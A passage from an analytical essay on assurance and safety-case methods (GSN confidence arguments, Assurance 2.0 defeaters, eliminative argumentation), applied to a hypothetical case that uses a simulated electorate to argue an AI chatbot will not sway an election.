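The closest working precedent for a confidence argument about E1 comes from biology, where researchers at York have used a version of GSN to argue that simulations are fit for their purpose. In *Using argument notation to engineer biological simulations with increased confidence*, Alden, Andrews and colleagues (2015) introduced Artoo, a web-based tool for building these arguments, and applied it to their own agent-based model of the developing gut in mouse embryos. Each agent is a cell that moves, responds to chemical signals and gathers with others in clusters. In a real mouse, these clusters mature into organs of the immune system called Peyer's patches. The researchers wanted to use the model to find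 possible reasons why cells behave differently near a forming cluster.

Alden and colleagues' top claim was that the model adequately represents the biology for this purpose. Four subclaims covered the biological data, the simplifications, the behaviour of individual cells after 12 hours and the clusters after 72 hours. The simplifications had some experimental support. The model contains one signalling chemical and one receptor, although biologists generally believe that three chemicals and two receptors drive the clustering. Alden and colleagues justified this by citing experiments in which blocking one receptor significantly changed the clusters and blocking the other did not.

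The best evidence concerned the cells at 12 hours. The researchers tracked real cells in a laboratory culture for an hour and measured how they moved. They then compared these measurements with the simulated cells, separately for cells within 50 micrometres of a cluster and for cells farther away. They found no significant difference in either case using a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. Such a test can miss a real difference when the samples are small, so this result is limited evidence that the model matches the real cells. Still, the comparison could have counted against the model, whereas E1 has not yet been tested in a way that could count against it.

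There was less evidence about the clusters. The model reproduced laboratory experiments in which biologists had disabled particular genes, but the team had no measurements of real clusters to compare with the simulated ones and relied on its biologists' opinion to judge the clusters' characteristics. Alden and colleagues marked the claim about these characteristics with a white diamond, meaning "undeveloped". They do not regard such a mark as a weakness in the simulation, since it shows other researchers where an experiment would be useful. They add, however, that safety cases do not permit undeveloped claims, since every claim in a safety case must ultimately rest on evidence.

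*Building confidence in quantitative systems pharmacology models* (Timmis, Alden and colleagues, 2017), a guide for drug researchers, extends the method to the whole process of building a model. It divides the process into seven steps, from defining the model's purpose to justifying the experiments run on it. The worked example simulates the immune response in the livers of mice infected with the parasite *Leishmania donovani*. The model is a Petri net, in which counters representing quantities of cells or parasites move between stores according to rules. The top claim is that the model captures the infection well enough to explore the effects of interleukin-10, a protein that helps regulate the immune response.

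The supporting evidence included published experiments, the opinions of collaborating scientists and analyses of how the results changed with the model's parameters. Timmis and colleagues considered code testing adequate if it covered 90 per cent of the statements and 90 per cent of the branches, with a manual review of the rest. They too left some claims undeveloped, including the claim that two signalling proteins, interferon and tumour necrosis factor, perform the same function, which would allow the modeller to merge them.

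They also ran the model with 600 combinations of parameter values to see how much of it was used. It contained 174 transitions, the rules that move counters from one store to another, each meant to represent a biological process. Forty-seven of them never operated. The simulated cells may never have reached the conditions that trigger those rules, or the model may contain an error. The model could easily have had this problem despite a well-organised account of its rationale. The researchers needed an experiment on the program to find the problem, but the account could then help them look for the cause.

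The third contribution, *Trustworthy agent-based simulation* (Zschaler and Polack, 2023), is a proposal with a small prototype. Zschaler and Polack return to the mouse-gut model and object that its argument diagram is essentially structured text. The argument holds only for one version of the program and one set of runs, and nothing warns the reader when either changes. They see a wider problem of trust in COVID-19 simulations, whose developers expressed confidence in them but were criticised for recording too little of their reasoning, notably about how they chose parameter values. Zschaler and Polack propose a family of specialised modelling languages that would connect each claim to the data, program version and statistical test behind it.

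Their prototype editor reproduces part of the mouse-gut argument, including the claim that simulated and laboratory data are statistically similar. When a user enters such a claim and chooses the Mann–Whitney test, the editor runs the test and adds the result to the diagram as evidence. In the demonstration, the test did not support the claim, and the editor coloured the evidence red. This would improve on a diagram that still cites an outdated result. It helps less when nobody has collected the necessary data, because the editor needs two data sets to compare and E1 has only one.

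All three papers deal with simulations built for research. When Alden and colleagues' model suggests a wrong explanation, biologists can test it in the laboratory, lose some time and money, and learn that the model was wrong. A white diamond is reasonable there because further experiments would check the simulation's results before they could cause harm. The election developer wants to use a simulation in place of the experiment. If the developer applied the biologists' notation honestly, the claim that simulated voters respond to M as real voters do would carry a white diamond, and by Alden and colleagues' account, a safety case could not leave that diamond in place.

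### Who decides that a gap is acceptable

The case for confidence arguments is that they make assumptions easier to challenge. The original diagram showed E1 only as a circle with a reassuring number inside, whereas the table above lets a reviewer find the unsupported assumption in a minute and ask for the missing experiment. The developer also has to explicitly record accepting an assumption that it might otherwise have accepted without anyone noticing.

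Yet the decisive phrase, "insufficient to cause concern", sets no fixed threshold. Hawkins and colleagues propose that the effort spent on a deficit should be proportionate to its risk, which experts estimate from how likely the assertion is to be false and how much that would damage the safety argument. This works reasonably well for a pump, because engineers can consult field reports from similar devices. For E1, the experts would have to estimate how likely it is that voters are more persuadable than the agents, but they would need the missing evidence to make that estimate.

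Effort is also a poor substitute for knowledge. Suppose the developer spends a million pounds on better survey data, more realistic social networks and an independent code review. The confidence argument now runs to a hundred pages, mostly about trustworthiness, but the developer still does not know whether real voters change their views more than simulated ones do. A busy official may well take the document's length as a sign that someone has dealt with the problem. Alden and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in their field, where a detailed rationale might make researchers less willing to challenge a simulation's results.

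After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case was riddled with errors and had missed the key dangers. As Hawkins recounts, Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. The Nimrod loss is a reason to doubt that requiring a document will produce the care that is supposed to go into it, though it does not show that confidence arguments fail. Hawkins uses it to argue for a more active search for danger.

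Defenders of the approach can reply that no method avoids this judgement. Hawkins and colleagues point out that authors could collect evidence forever, so someone must eventually decide that the remaining deficits are tolerable. An author who writes no confidence argument makes the same decision without disclosing it. Defenders can add that their rules, honestly applied, give the right answer about E1. The deficit affects the only evidence for C2, and a moderate error would make C2 false, so a competent reviewer should reject the step.

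This reply succeeds for E1 as it stands, but it weakens the idea that a confidence argument can license evidence. In the pump example, the author can accept doubts about the design document because engineers test the pump. In the mouse-gut example, the claim about cell movement has support because researchers measured real cells. The structure of the argument helped readers find this support but did not create it. The rules also do not settle less obvious cases. If the simulation had given 0.4 points, C2 would survive unless real voters were more than 2.5 times as easy to persuade as the agents. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether that margin is sufficient, and both could cite Hawkins and colleagues.

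A rival position is that a safety case needs no separate confidence argument if its inferences are properly justified. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 sets such a standard by requiring subclaims to guarantee the claim above them. To meet it, the developer would have to state "simulated voters respond to M as real voters do" as a side claim in the main argument, where every reader would see it, rather than in a second document that fewer people open.

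Defenders of separation answer that a main argument full of such conditions becomes unreadable, and Hawkins and colleagues report from preliminary experience that separation makes safety arguments shorter and clearer. This part of the dispute is about layout, since an honest author would state the same missing fact under either arrangement. The two sides disagree more deeply about how much doubt may remain. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most safety arguments make their conclusions only probable and let authors tolerate some deficits, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby want an argument whose conclusion follows from its premises.

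## The Assurance 2.0 view that no open doubt may remain

The strict standard of Assurance 2.0 comes from industries in which tests alone cannot show that a system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give the example of commercial aircraft. Regulators expect catastrophic failures to be so rare that none will occur in the working life of a type of plane, which allows about one failure in a billion flying hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run as long again is about 50 per cent, so tests alone would have to last around 115,000 years. Engineers manage with far less because they have other reasons to believe that the design contains few serious faults, if any. If they are already 95 per cent confident of that and the system passes a test without failing, they can expect it to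 run for roughly ten times the length of the test without a critical failure. Much of the assurance comes from the argument for the design, and a gap in that argument could conceal a fatal flaw.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require the argument to be indefeasible, a term from the theory of knowledge. An argument is indefeasible when its developers have searched for doubts and answered them so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Some doubts may stay unresolved. For example, a system built to survive the failure of one sensor might lose two, and its developers can accept that risk if past records suggest that planning for one is enough. But they must examine every known doubt and keep searching while credible doubts may still be undiscovered.

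### Why each step has to be deductive

In a deductive step, the parent claim must be true if the subclaims are true. In an inductive step, true subclaims only make the parent claim likely. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, use the example of an electrician who has installed a new light. The electrician argues that the light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. This sounds convincing, but it is deductive only with a further premise, that nothing else could be wrong. In Assurance 2.0, such a premise is a side-claim, and the author draws it in the diagram next to the subclaims. Every step then has the same logical form:

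side-claim and all subclaims → parent claim

The side-claim needs evidence or an argument of its own, unless the author openly declares it an assumption.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, defend the requirement by arguing that every inductive step contains an "anonymous doubt". If the subclaims merely suggest the parent claim, either the reasoning is wrong or a subclaim is missing, and reviewers cannot test a subclaim that nobody has written down. While a safety case is in draft, Bloomfield and Rushby let the author fill the gap with a side-claim that reads "something missing here". This side-claim has no evidence under it, so it stays in the diagram as a reminder until someone finds the missing premise.

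The conclusion of a deductive step is no more certain than its premises, which only have to be "reasonable or plausible". If the electrician tested the wiring carelessly, the light may fail even though the reasoning was valid. The deductive form helps because any doubt about the conclusion must be a doubt about a premise, and a reviewer can point to that premise.

### Five kinds of step

Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five kinds of step, called blocks, so that authors know what they have to justify at each point. In the election case, the developer could use all five:

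- **Concretion** replaces a vague claim with a precise one. C0 says that M creates no unacceptable risk to the election, so the developer has to state what would be unacceptable, such as a shift of 1 point or more in vote intention. The side-claim is that the precise version covers everything the vague one was meant to cover.
- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, here one subclaim about shifts in vote intention and another about false information on where to vote. The side-claim is that there is no third kind of harm.
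- **Calculation** derives one figure from others. The developer might work out the shift in the whole electorate from separate figures for heavy users, light users and everyone else. The side-claim is that the formula is right.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another. The step from C1, about simulated voters, to C2, about real ones, is a substitution.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a piece of evidence to a claim, as in the step from E1 to C1.

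The original diagram, with C2 alone under C0, breaks these rules. C2 does not guarantee C0, because M could send voters to the wrong polling station without changing anyone's mind. Under Hawkins and colleagues' approach, the developer dealt with this problem in the confidence argument by noting that another branch covered false information and that recent elections were not close. In Assurance 2.0, both points have to be in the main argument. The point about false information becomes a second subclaim, and the point about recent elections becomes a side-claim that the coming election will not be close enough for a shift of under 1 point to matter. This wording makes it clear that the side-claim is a forecast, which the margins of past elections support but do not guarantee.

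### Theories that justify a step

People writing a safety case can seldom prove from scratch that a certain kind of evidence supports a certain kind of claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want specialists to work this out separately, in what they call an assurance theory, and other experts to review it. The safety case then cites the theory and adds side-claims that the theory is credible and applies to the system. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that authors will eventually assemble most of a safety case from such theories, some approved in advance.

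One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, about human behaviour, comes from a tutorial by the safety researcher Michael Holloway, in which a teenager called Jon wants his father to let a friend, Tim, drive him to a game. Holloway's argument that Tim is a safe driver has four parts: Tim has met the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how Jon's father could know that these are the right four points and that they are enough. They would prefer him to rely on a theory of young men's driving, written by people who know the accident statistics and risk factors. The argument would then have to show only that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim.

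Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) use the same example in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* to show how much a reviewer has to check by hand. For instance, the argument doesn't address the condition of Tim's car, and a letter praising his driving might mention a minor accident missing from the official record. A good theory would list such points in advance.

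The driving example shows that Bloomfield and Rushby think an assurance theory can cover human behaviour. But a theory of young men's driving would draw on records of what real drivers did, and a theory connecting simulated electorates to real ones would likewise need records of how real voters behaved.

### From the simulation report to real voters

In an Assurance 2.0 argument, the evidence supports a measured claim, which is then used to support a useful claim. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a case from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Those that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to support the useful claim that armour on the fuselage would save the most planes. But the useful claim was about survival, and the figures described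 only damage to planes that had survived. Properly stated, the measured claim was that a plane could take heavy damage to the fuselage and still return. The statistician Abraham Wald inferred that planes with heavy damage to the engine had not come back, and advised putting the armour there.

The wording of C1 needs similar care. In Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper, an analyst uses a test report to argue that a system rarely fails and at first writes the measured claim as "Passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so the analyst changes the claim to N successive tests without a failure and no failures at any other time. C1 has the same weakness as the analyst's first wording, because a developer could truthfully write it after running the simulation 300 times and reporting the best 100 runs, or after adjusting the agents until the shift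 looked small. C1 should therefore add that these were the only runs and that the developer fixed the settings beforehand. The program's records can establish both points, so the step from E1 to C1 remains easy.

The developer needs a theory to get from C1 to C2. The analyst in the 2020 paper has one, the statistical theory of testing. If a system failed at least once in a thousand attempts on average, the chance of seeing no failure in 4,600 independent attempts would be at most 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent. This is why a manipulation safety case would need 4,600 attempts. The conclusion follows if the theory's side-claims hold, chiefly that the attempts are independent and resemble those the system will face in use.

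An equivalent theory for E1 would have to say how large the real shift can be when a simulation of a certain kind produces a certain result. In its simplest form, it would supply a number k such that:

real shift ≤ k × simulated shift

With a simulated shift of 0.7 points, C2 follows if k is below 1.43, the same limit as in the confidence argument. Whoever proposes the theory would have to find k by comparing many simulations with real campaigns, and state which electorates, persuading models and kinds of simulated voter the value applies to. The developer has no such theory to cite, so C1 supports conclusions only about the simulation.

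### How a doubt affects the claims above it

A safety case can fail because its parts do not fit together or because one of its premises is untrue. Software can check the fit, but people have to judge the premises. The tool that Bloomfield and Rushby helped to develop assumes that every step is sound until someone attaches a defeater to it, and then works out which other claims the defeater affects. Each claim has one of three statuses: true, false or unsupported. In slightly simplified form, Bloomfield and colleagues' rules are:

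| Situation | Status of the claim |
|---|---|
| The evidence for a measured claim is present | True |
| The author has declared the claim an assumption | True |
| The claim has nothing under it | Unsupported |
| The side-claim and all the subclaims are true | True |
| The side-claim or any subclaim is false or unsupported | Unsupported |
| The evidence strongly contradicts a useful claim | False |
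| A defeater of the claim is true, or nobody has resolved it | Unsupported |
| Every defeater of the claim is false, or the author has accepted it as a residual doubt | The same as without the defeaters |

(A defeater that states the exact opposite of a claim has its own rules, which matter mainly for eliminative argumentation.)

The electric light example shows how strict the rules are. A critic objects that a light that works today can fail next month, because the bulb, switch or wiring might soon wear out. The critic attaches this defeater to the side-claim that these three parts are all that matter. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but nobody checks the switch or the wiring, so the defeater remains unresolved. The side-claim becomes unsupported, and so does the claim that the light is OK, although all three original subclaims are still true. Bloomfield and colleagues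 would then extend the argument to cover whether the light will keep working as well as whether it works now.

A false subclaim leaves its parent unsupported rather than false, because the argument shows only that the parent is true if its premises are. For example, if C2 were false and M moved vote intention by 2 points, the election might still be safe because the leading candidate was 15 points ahead. This argument for C0 would fail, but a better one might exist. The distinction may matter little for the release decision. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that "unsupported" amounts to "no" if the question is whether the argument has established that a system is safe.

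Suppose a reviewer attaches a defeater, D1, to the step from C1 to C2: "Nobody has compared the simulation with real changes of opinion." A defeater of a step affects the claim that the step supports, which here is C2. C2 changes from true to unsupported as soon as the reviewer adds D1, before anyone has investigated it. C0 depends on C2, so it also becomes unsupported, even if the developer has proved every other branch. C1 stays true because the simulation did produce 0.7 points.

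The investigation into whether D1 is true will be short, since the developer's own report confirms it. C2 will still be unsupported, so the developer will then have to revise the argument or change the system. In GSN, experts would instead judge how D1 affects C2 and C0.

### What the developer can do about the defeater

The most direct response is to refute D1. Because D1 is the objection that nobody has compared the simulation with real changes of opinion, the developer can refute it only by making that comparison. The result must also support C2. If it showed that real voters were twice as easy to persuade as the agents, D1 would be refuted, but the estimated shift would rise to 1.4 points and C2 would fail.

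The developer could instead argue that the missing comparison does not matter, by attaching a second defeater to D1. It might cite Shanghai AI Lab's finding that a simulated voter was easier to persuade than people were. A reviewer could challenge that defeater because the laboratory tested a different simulated voter. Even if both points were plausible, the second defeater would be unsupported until someone settled the challenge, so D1 would remain unresolved and C2 would still be unsupported.

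Another response is to weaken C2. If the shift grows in proportion to persuadability, C1 supports a conditional version of C2: M would shift vote intention by less than 1 point if real voters are at most 1.43 times as easy to persuade as the agents. The argument for C0 then needs that condition as a separate subclaim, which makes the missing premise explicit, but there is no evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this approach as one of two ways to add a missing premise, and note that it may have the advantage of leaving the existing argument intact.

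Changing the system is more promising. Suppose the developer gives only 0.5 per cent of voters access to M until the election is over. Even if all of them switched to the same candidate, that candidate's share would rise by only 0.5 points. It could rise by 1 point only if each of them, on average, also won over at least one other voter. The developer would not need E1, because C2 would follow from this arithmetic and a side-claim that they will not win over that many others, which is far easier to believe than any of the simulation's assumptions about persuasion.

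Aircraft makers do something similar. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that on the first day of service, makers need assurance only for the first few planes and the first few months, and can extend it as flying experience accumulates. A developer could also widen access to M in stages, but it would learn more slowly because elections are years apart.

Finally, the developer might try to accept D1 as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this only if the likelihood of having wrongly judged the doubt harmless, combined with its worst possible consequences, is below a threshold for concern. They sort the risks into four levels:

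- Significant: the risk from a single doubt is above the threshold, so the developer has to remove or reduce it.
- Minor: each risk is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. Ten unconfirmed warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable, and a hundred might not.
- Manageable: the developer has shown that a whole class of minor risks stays below the threshold in total.
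- Negligible: even a large number of such doubts would be trivial, as with complaints about programming style.

Only manageable and negligible risks may remain in a finished case.

For D1, the worst consequence is that M changes who wins a national election. Suppose the developer will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of that. Under the worst-case assumption that any shift of 1 point or more changes the winner, it has to show that the chance of real voters being more than 1.43 times as persuadable as the agents is below 1 in 10,000. If it may take into account that only one election in twenty is close enough for such a shift to matter, the limit rises to 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. Without a comparison between the agents and real voters, the developer cannot show that the chance is below either limit.

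Bloomfield and Rushby also do not accept any remaining doubt about whether the subclaims entail the parent claim, because such a doubt could have serious consequences and "cannot be considered merely 'residual'". D1 is a doubt of this kind, because it concerns whether C1 supports C2 at all. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a known gap in the argument such as the possibility of a second sensor failure, which engineers accept because they have records of how often sensors fail. A developer could not defend D1 in the same way, because there are no records of how often simulated electorates give misleading results.

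### Whether claims about society can meet the standard

These rules make it hard to use unvalidated evidence unnoticed. The developer cannot just draw an arrow from E1 to C2, because the substitution step requires a named theory and side-claims that the theory is credible and applicable. A reviewer who knows the method would ask for the theory first and find that none exists.

However, the rules do not exclude E1. The developer could declare "simulated voters respond to M as real voters do" an assumption. The software would then count it as true, and if the other branches were complete, C2 and C0 would also be true. The same would happen if nobody had attached D1, because the software treats steps as sound by default. Bloomfield and Rushby require a justification for every assumption and expect developers and reviewers to search actively for defeaters, so a careful review should prevent both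 outcomes. But this protection depends on the reviewers, and a careless or hurried team could still produce a diagram in which every claim is marked true.

Critics object that the deductive standard is wrong for most real arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby's style of argument is called "natural language deductivism", a term the philosopher Trudy Govier introduced to criticize the style for misrepresenting how people argue informally. The objection seems especially apt for claims about society, because social scientists find tendencies with many exceptions. A pattern from one campaign may not hold in the next, and no one is likely to discover a law that fixes how an electorate will respond to a new chatbot. Critics can also argue that adding the premise "if the subclaims are true, so is the parent claim" makes any step deductive, but moves the doubt to that premise without reducing it.

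Bloomfield and Rushby reply that non-deductive steps hide missing subclaims, so moving the doubt into a stated premise is an improvement. This is convincing about the form of the argument. Limiting M to 0.5 per cent of voters gives a deductive argument about an electorate, and its side-claim is a statement about people that evidence could support or refute. The inequality with k would also make the step from C1 to C2 deductive, even though k would be an estimate from imperfect data. The election case still lacks evidence for the premise, but an inductive argument would need that evidence just as much.

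The reply is less convincing about indefeasibility. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, its hazards and how its developers have dealt with them. They write mainly about conventional computer-based systems, such as flight control and nuclear power generation, and discuss AI in separate papers. Murugesan and colleagues illustrate their software with a small surveillance drone and report other trials on avionics and nuclear reactors. Engineers designed these systems, so they can consult specifications and trace a failure to a component. Nobody designed the electorate, and a scandal, a new app or a change in how people use M could alter how voters respond in ways that no list of defeaters anticipated. M raises a similar problem. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that evaluators may be unable to assure AI systems after the fact,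 because these systems lack the kind of design that would give reasons to believe claims about them.

Bloomfield and Rushby soften the standard in practice. They concede that authors may be unable to make some steps deductive and ask for arguments that are "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Authors must record the remaining gaps as assumptions or residual doubts, and for now experts set the threshold for concern and judge whether a doubt falls below it. In borderline cases, this gives experts almost as much discretion as Hawkins and colleagues give authors, who may accept deficits that are "insufficient to cause concern".

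Reviewers also can't tell much from the three statuses about how far an argument is from success. Suppose a second developer had compared its simulation with real opinion changes in three campaigns and found k to be about 1.2 each time, but had too few cases to rule out 1.5. Its version of C2 would probably be unsupported, like the first developer's, although its evidence would be much better. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to calculate degrees of confidence, but strictly speaking it applies only to arguments that reviewers have already judged sound.

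## The eliminative view that confidence grows as doubts are removed

A developer whose claim has the status "unsupported" may want to know how much work remains. Eliminative argumentation lists the reasons to doubt the claim and records which ones the developer has removed. Each removal adds to confidence, which Goodenough describes as "absence of doubt" in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015). On this view, E1 supports C2 only if it removes a reason for doubting C2, so merely agreeing with C2 isn't enough.

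### Bacon's method and the form of the argument

In 1620, Francis Bacon proposed that investigators establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false, a method known as eliminative induction. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later built a theory of probability on it, and Goodenough and colleagues applied that theory to safety cases in 2012. They combined it with defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a good argument. Such arguments have the form:

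if E, then usually C, unless R, S, T, …

Here E is the evidence, C is the claim, and the letters after "unless" are defeaters. For example, Tweety is a bird, so Tweety can fly, unless Tweety is a penguin. The formula itself ends in dots because nobody knows all the exceptions.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) lists five main elements in the notation for these arguments: claims, evidence, inference rules, defeaters and terminators. An inference rule spells out the "if … then" that an arrow in GSN leaves unstated. A terminator ends a branch of the argument. The terminator "Assumed OK" means that the answer to a doubt is too obvious to need more evidence, and "Is OK" means that an inference rule is true by definition.

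Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), use the example of a medical device whose makers claim that the markings on its keypad are unambiguous. The claim would be false if experts found an ambiguity in the design, or if users pressed wrong keys because they misread the markings. The makers have a favourable expert review and logs that show no such errors. But this evidence has possible faults of its own, so six more specific doubts replace the original two:

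- The experts reviewed an out-of-date design (undermining).
- The review process was poor (undercutting).
- The logs were inaccurate (undermining).
- There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity (undercutting).
- The users in the trials were not typical (undercutting).
- The conditions of use were not typical (undercutting).

In the keypad example, the makers have removed the first four of the six doubts, so confidence in the claim is 4|6, which Goodenough and colleagues read as "4 out of 6". In general, i|n means that i of the n doubts identified so far have been removed. A score of 0|n means that all the identified doubts remain, which does not make the claim false, and n|n means that none remain. The two remaining doubts in the example, about untypical users and untypical conditions, closely resemble the doubts about a simulated electorate.

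### Eight doubts about the election claim

To put C2 in this form, the developer first writes out the inference rule: "If the simulated shift is below 1 point, the real shift will be too." The developer then lists reasons to doubt the claim, the evidence and the rule. A reasonable first list has eight:

| Doubt | Kind | Evidence that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Field data from a real campaign show a shift of 1 point or more | Rebutting | A field study large enough to detect a 1-point shift that finds a smaller one |
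| The agents' answers change with the wording of their prompts | Undermining | Reruns with many different wordings, all with a shift below 1 point |
| The agents' opinions vary less than people's | Undercutting | A survey in which real voters' opinions are no more varied than the agents', both overall and within social groups |
| Nobody has fitted the agents' response to persuasion to human data | Undercutting | An experiment in which people talk to M, then a rerun with agents adjusted to move as far as people do, with a shift still below 1 point |
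| A stated intention need not become a vote | Undercutting | A survey that asks the same people how they intend to vote and later how they voted, and finds that the two shifts are similar |
| The network of contacts is unrealistic | Undercutting | Reruns with a wide range of networks, based on surveys of who discusses politics with whom, all with a shift below 1 point |
| The agents share training data with M | Undercutting | Reruns with agents whose LLM learned from different texts, or a comparison with people |
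| A campaigner adapts M's messages until they shift opinion by 1 point or more | Rebutting | Trials in which experienced campaigners use M on real participants and cannot achieve an effect that large |

The doubt about wording attacks the evidence, because the figure in E1 would merely reflect how the prompt was phrased if "You are a nurse of 45" and "Answer as a nurse of 45 would" gave shifts of 0.7 and 1.3 points. Variety matters because near-identical agents may include too few waverers, whose minds a short conversation could change. Shared training data could cause an error in either direction. The agents' LLM may already have learned M's arguments and hardly react to them, or it may find M's style unusually convincing.

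The doubt about stated intention is a borderline case. C2 mentions only vote intention, so strictly the doubt weakens the step from C2 to C0. The doubt is on the list because C2 is useless to the developer without that step.

The absence of contrary field data means nothing if nobody has run a suitable field study, so the developer can't cross off the doubt about such data just by arguing that none exist. The keypad's makers faced the same problem, since logs without errors are reassuring only if there were enough trials.

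If a doubt is justified, the developer again has to change the system or the claim. If campaigners could use M to move opinion by a point, for example, the developer could stop M from writing campaign messages, or restrict C2 to ordinary users and deal with campaigners elsewhere in the safety case.

Suppose the developer reruns the simulation with fifty wordings and twenty networks, and the shift stays below 1 point every time. That removes two doubts, so the score for C2 is 2|8. Removing these two took only computer time, but most of the remaining doubts can be removed only with data about real people. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) includes an undercutting doubt about the model even for mathematical proofs.

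### What the score measures

Goodenough and colleagues say that a score of 2|8 is neither a fraction nor a probability, so it does not mean 25 per cent. They illustrate the difference with a program that has four sections. Each section has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that makes it fail whenever it runs. Before any test, the probability that the program has no such error is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. One successful test that runs three of the sections raises this probability only to 0.999, but it raises the score for the four possible errors from 0|4 to 3|4. Conversely, if 15,000 successful tests are enough to remove a doubt about reliability, another 15,000 leave the score unchanged, although most people would find them reassuring.

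The score also depends on how the developer divides up the doubts and where it places them. The developer could split the doubt about wording into three separate doubts about the wording of the voters' descriptions, the wording of the question about voting and the order of the candidates. If the fifty reruns already varied all three, the score would rise from 2|8 to 4|10 without any new evidence. Moving the doubt about stated intention to the step from C2 to C0 would change the score from 2|8 to 2|7, again without new evidence.

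Goodenough and colleagues found the same effect in their own example. Their program has two routes through its four sections, and the single test follows one of them. If the argument lists a possible error for each route instead of each section, the same test gives 1|2 instead of 3|4, with one doubt remaining either way. They concluded that scores from different arguments cannot be compared, and in 2013 they added that "the denominator is not so interesting". They care about the doubts that remain, because someone can examine those and decide whether they justify more work.

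This reply deals with the split, since six doubts remain at both 2|8 and 4|10. But an author can also reduce the number of remaining doubts by merging them. The doubts about variety, persuasion and shared training data could become a single doubt about whether the agents respond as real voters would, which would reduce the six to four. Only the content of the list stays the same however the doubts are split or merged.

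Counting also gives every doubt the same weight. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that a score should reflect how likely or important each doubt is, but leave that problem for later work. In the election case, the developer could remove every doubt except the one about persuasion and reach 7|8, yet C2 would still be false if real voters were more than 1.43 times as easy to persuade as the agents.

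The proponents are therefore right that the method's value lies in its list of doubts, but this weakens the idea that confidence grows with each removal. Removing a real doubt is progress, but the method doesn't measure how much. It does let a reader see what kind of progress someone has made, which a bare "unsupported" does not. For example, the second developer in the previous section compared its simulation with three campaigns and found real shifts about 1.2 times as large as the simulated ones. It could divide its doubt about persuasion into the doubt that the true ratio is above 2 and the doubt that it is between 1.43 and 2. The three campaigns might remove the first doubt but not the second. This split is legitimate because the evidence affects the two doubts differently.

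### Exact defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 represents this style of argument with an exact defeater, which states the negation of the claim it points to, so refuting the defeater establishes the claim. In the electric light example, the author attaches the exact defeater "The light is faulty" to the claim that the light is OK, then refutes it by ruling out faults in the bulb, the switch and the wiring. Other defeaters, which Bloomfield and colleagues call "exploratory", become commentary once resolved, whereas an exact defeater remains a step in the main argument. Bloomfield and colleagues generally prefer positive arguments, but they accept negative ones as a guard against confirmation bias.

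The exact defeater of C2 is "M would shift vote intention by 1 point or more." Of the eight doubts, only the contrary field data and the adaptive campaigner belong under it, because only they would make C2 false. The other six would have to be exploratory defeaters. An unrealistic network, for example, is a reason to distrust the simulation, but it does not imply that M shifts vote intention. Under Assurance 2.0, a single unresolved exploratory defeater leaves C2 unsupported.

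The developer would also need to list the ways M could move an electorate by a point. M could persuade its users directly, users could pass on its arguments, or campaigners could use it to write better messages. Refuting these possibilities requires evidence about voters and M, whereas most of the eight doubts concern the quality of E1.

But refuting every possibility on the list proves the claim only if the list is complete. Under the rules that Bloomfield and colleagues give for such a list, read literally, "The light is faulty" is true if any listed fault is real and otherwise unsupported, even if someone has refuted every listed fault. To conclude that the light is not faulty, the author also has to show that it is faulty *only if* one of the listed faults is present.

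### Finding and recording doubts

The argument depends on the list of defeaters, so researchers have tested whether language models can help to write it. In an early experiment, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gave GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, one claim at a time with no background information, and compared its defeaters with those of human analysts. One safety case, for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, had 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The other, for a drone's battery, had 6 claims and 20 defeaters. The model fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters, partly matched over a third and missed fewer than 15 per cent. For the drone, it also produced five plausible new ones, including birds attacking the drone and prolonging its flight.

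The misses are more relevant to E1 than the matches, because the model had trouble identifying doubts about unstated assumptions. One claim about the collider relied on the loss of a 10 MHz signal to detect a problem. The analysts questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model's output omitted this doubt. Many doubts about E1 also concern unstated assumptions, since the simulation's main assumptions are hidden inside the LLM that plays the voters. Newer models may do much better, but they may also overlook ways in which LLMs differ from people.

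Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Its answers averaged 1.40 on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). This result shows that the model could describe the notation accurately, but the questions did not test whether it could find the important doubts in a real safety case.

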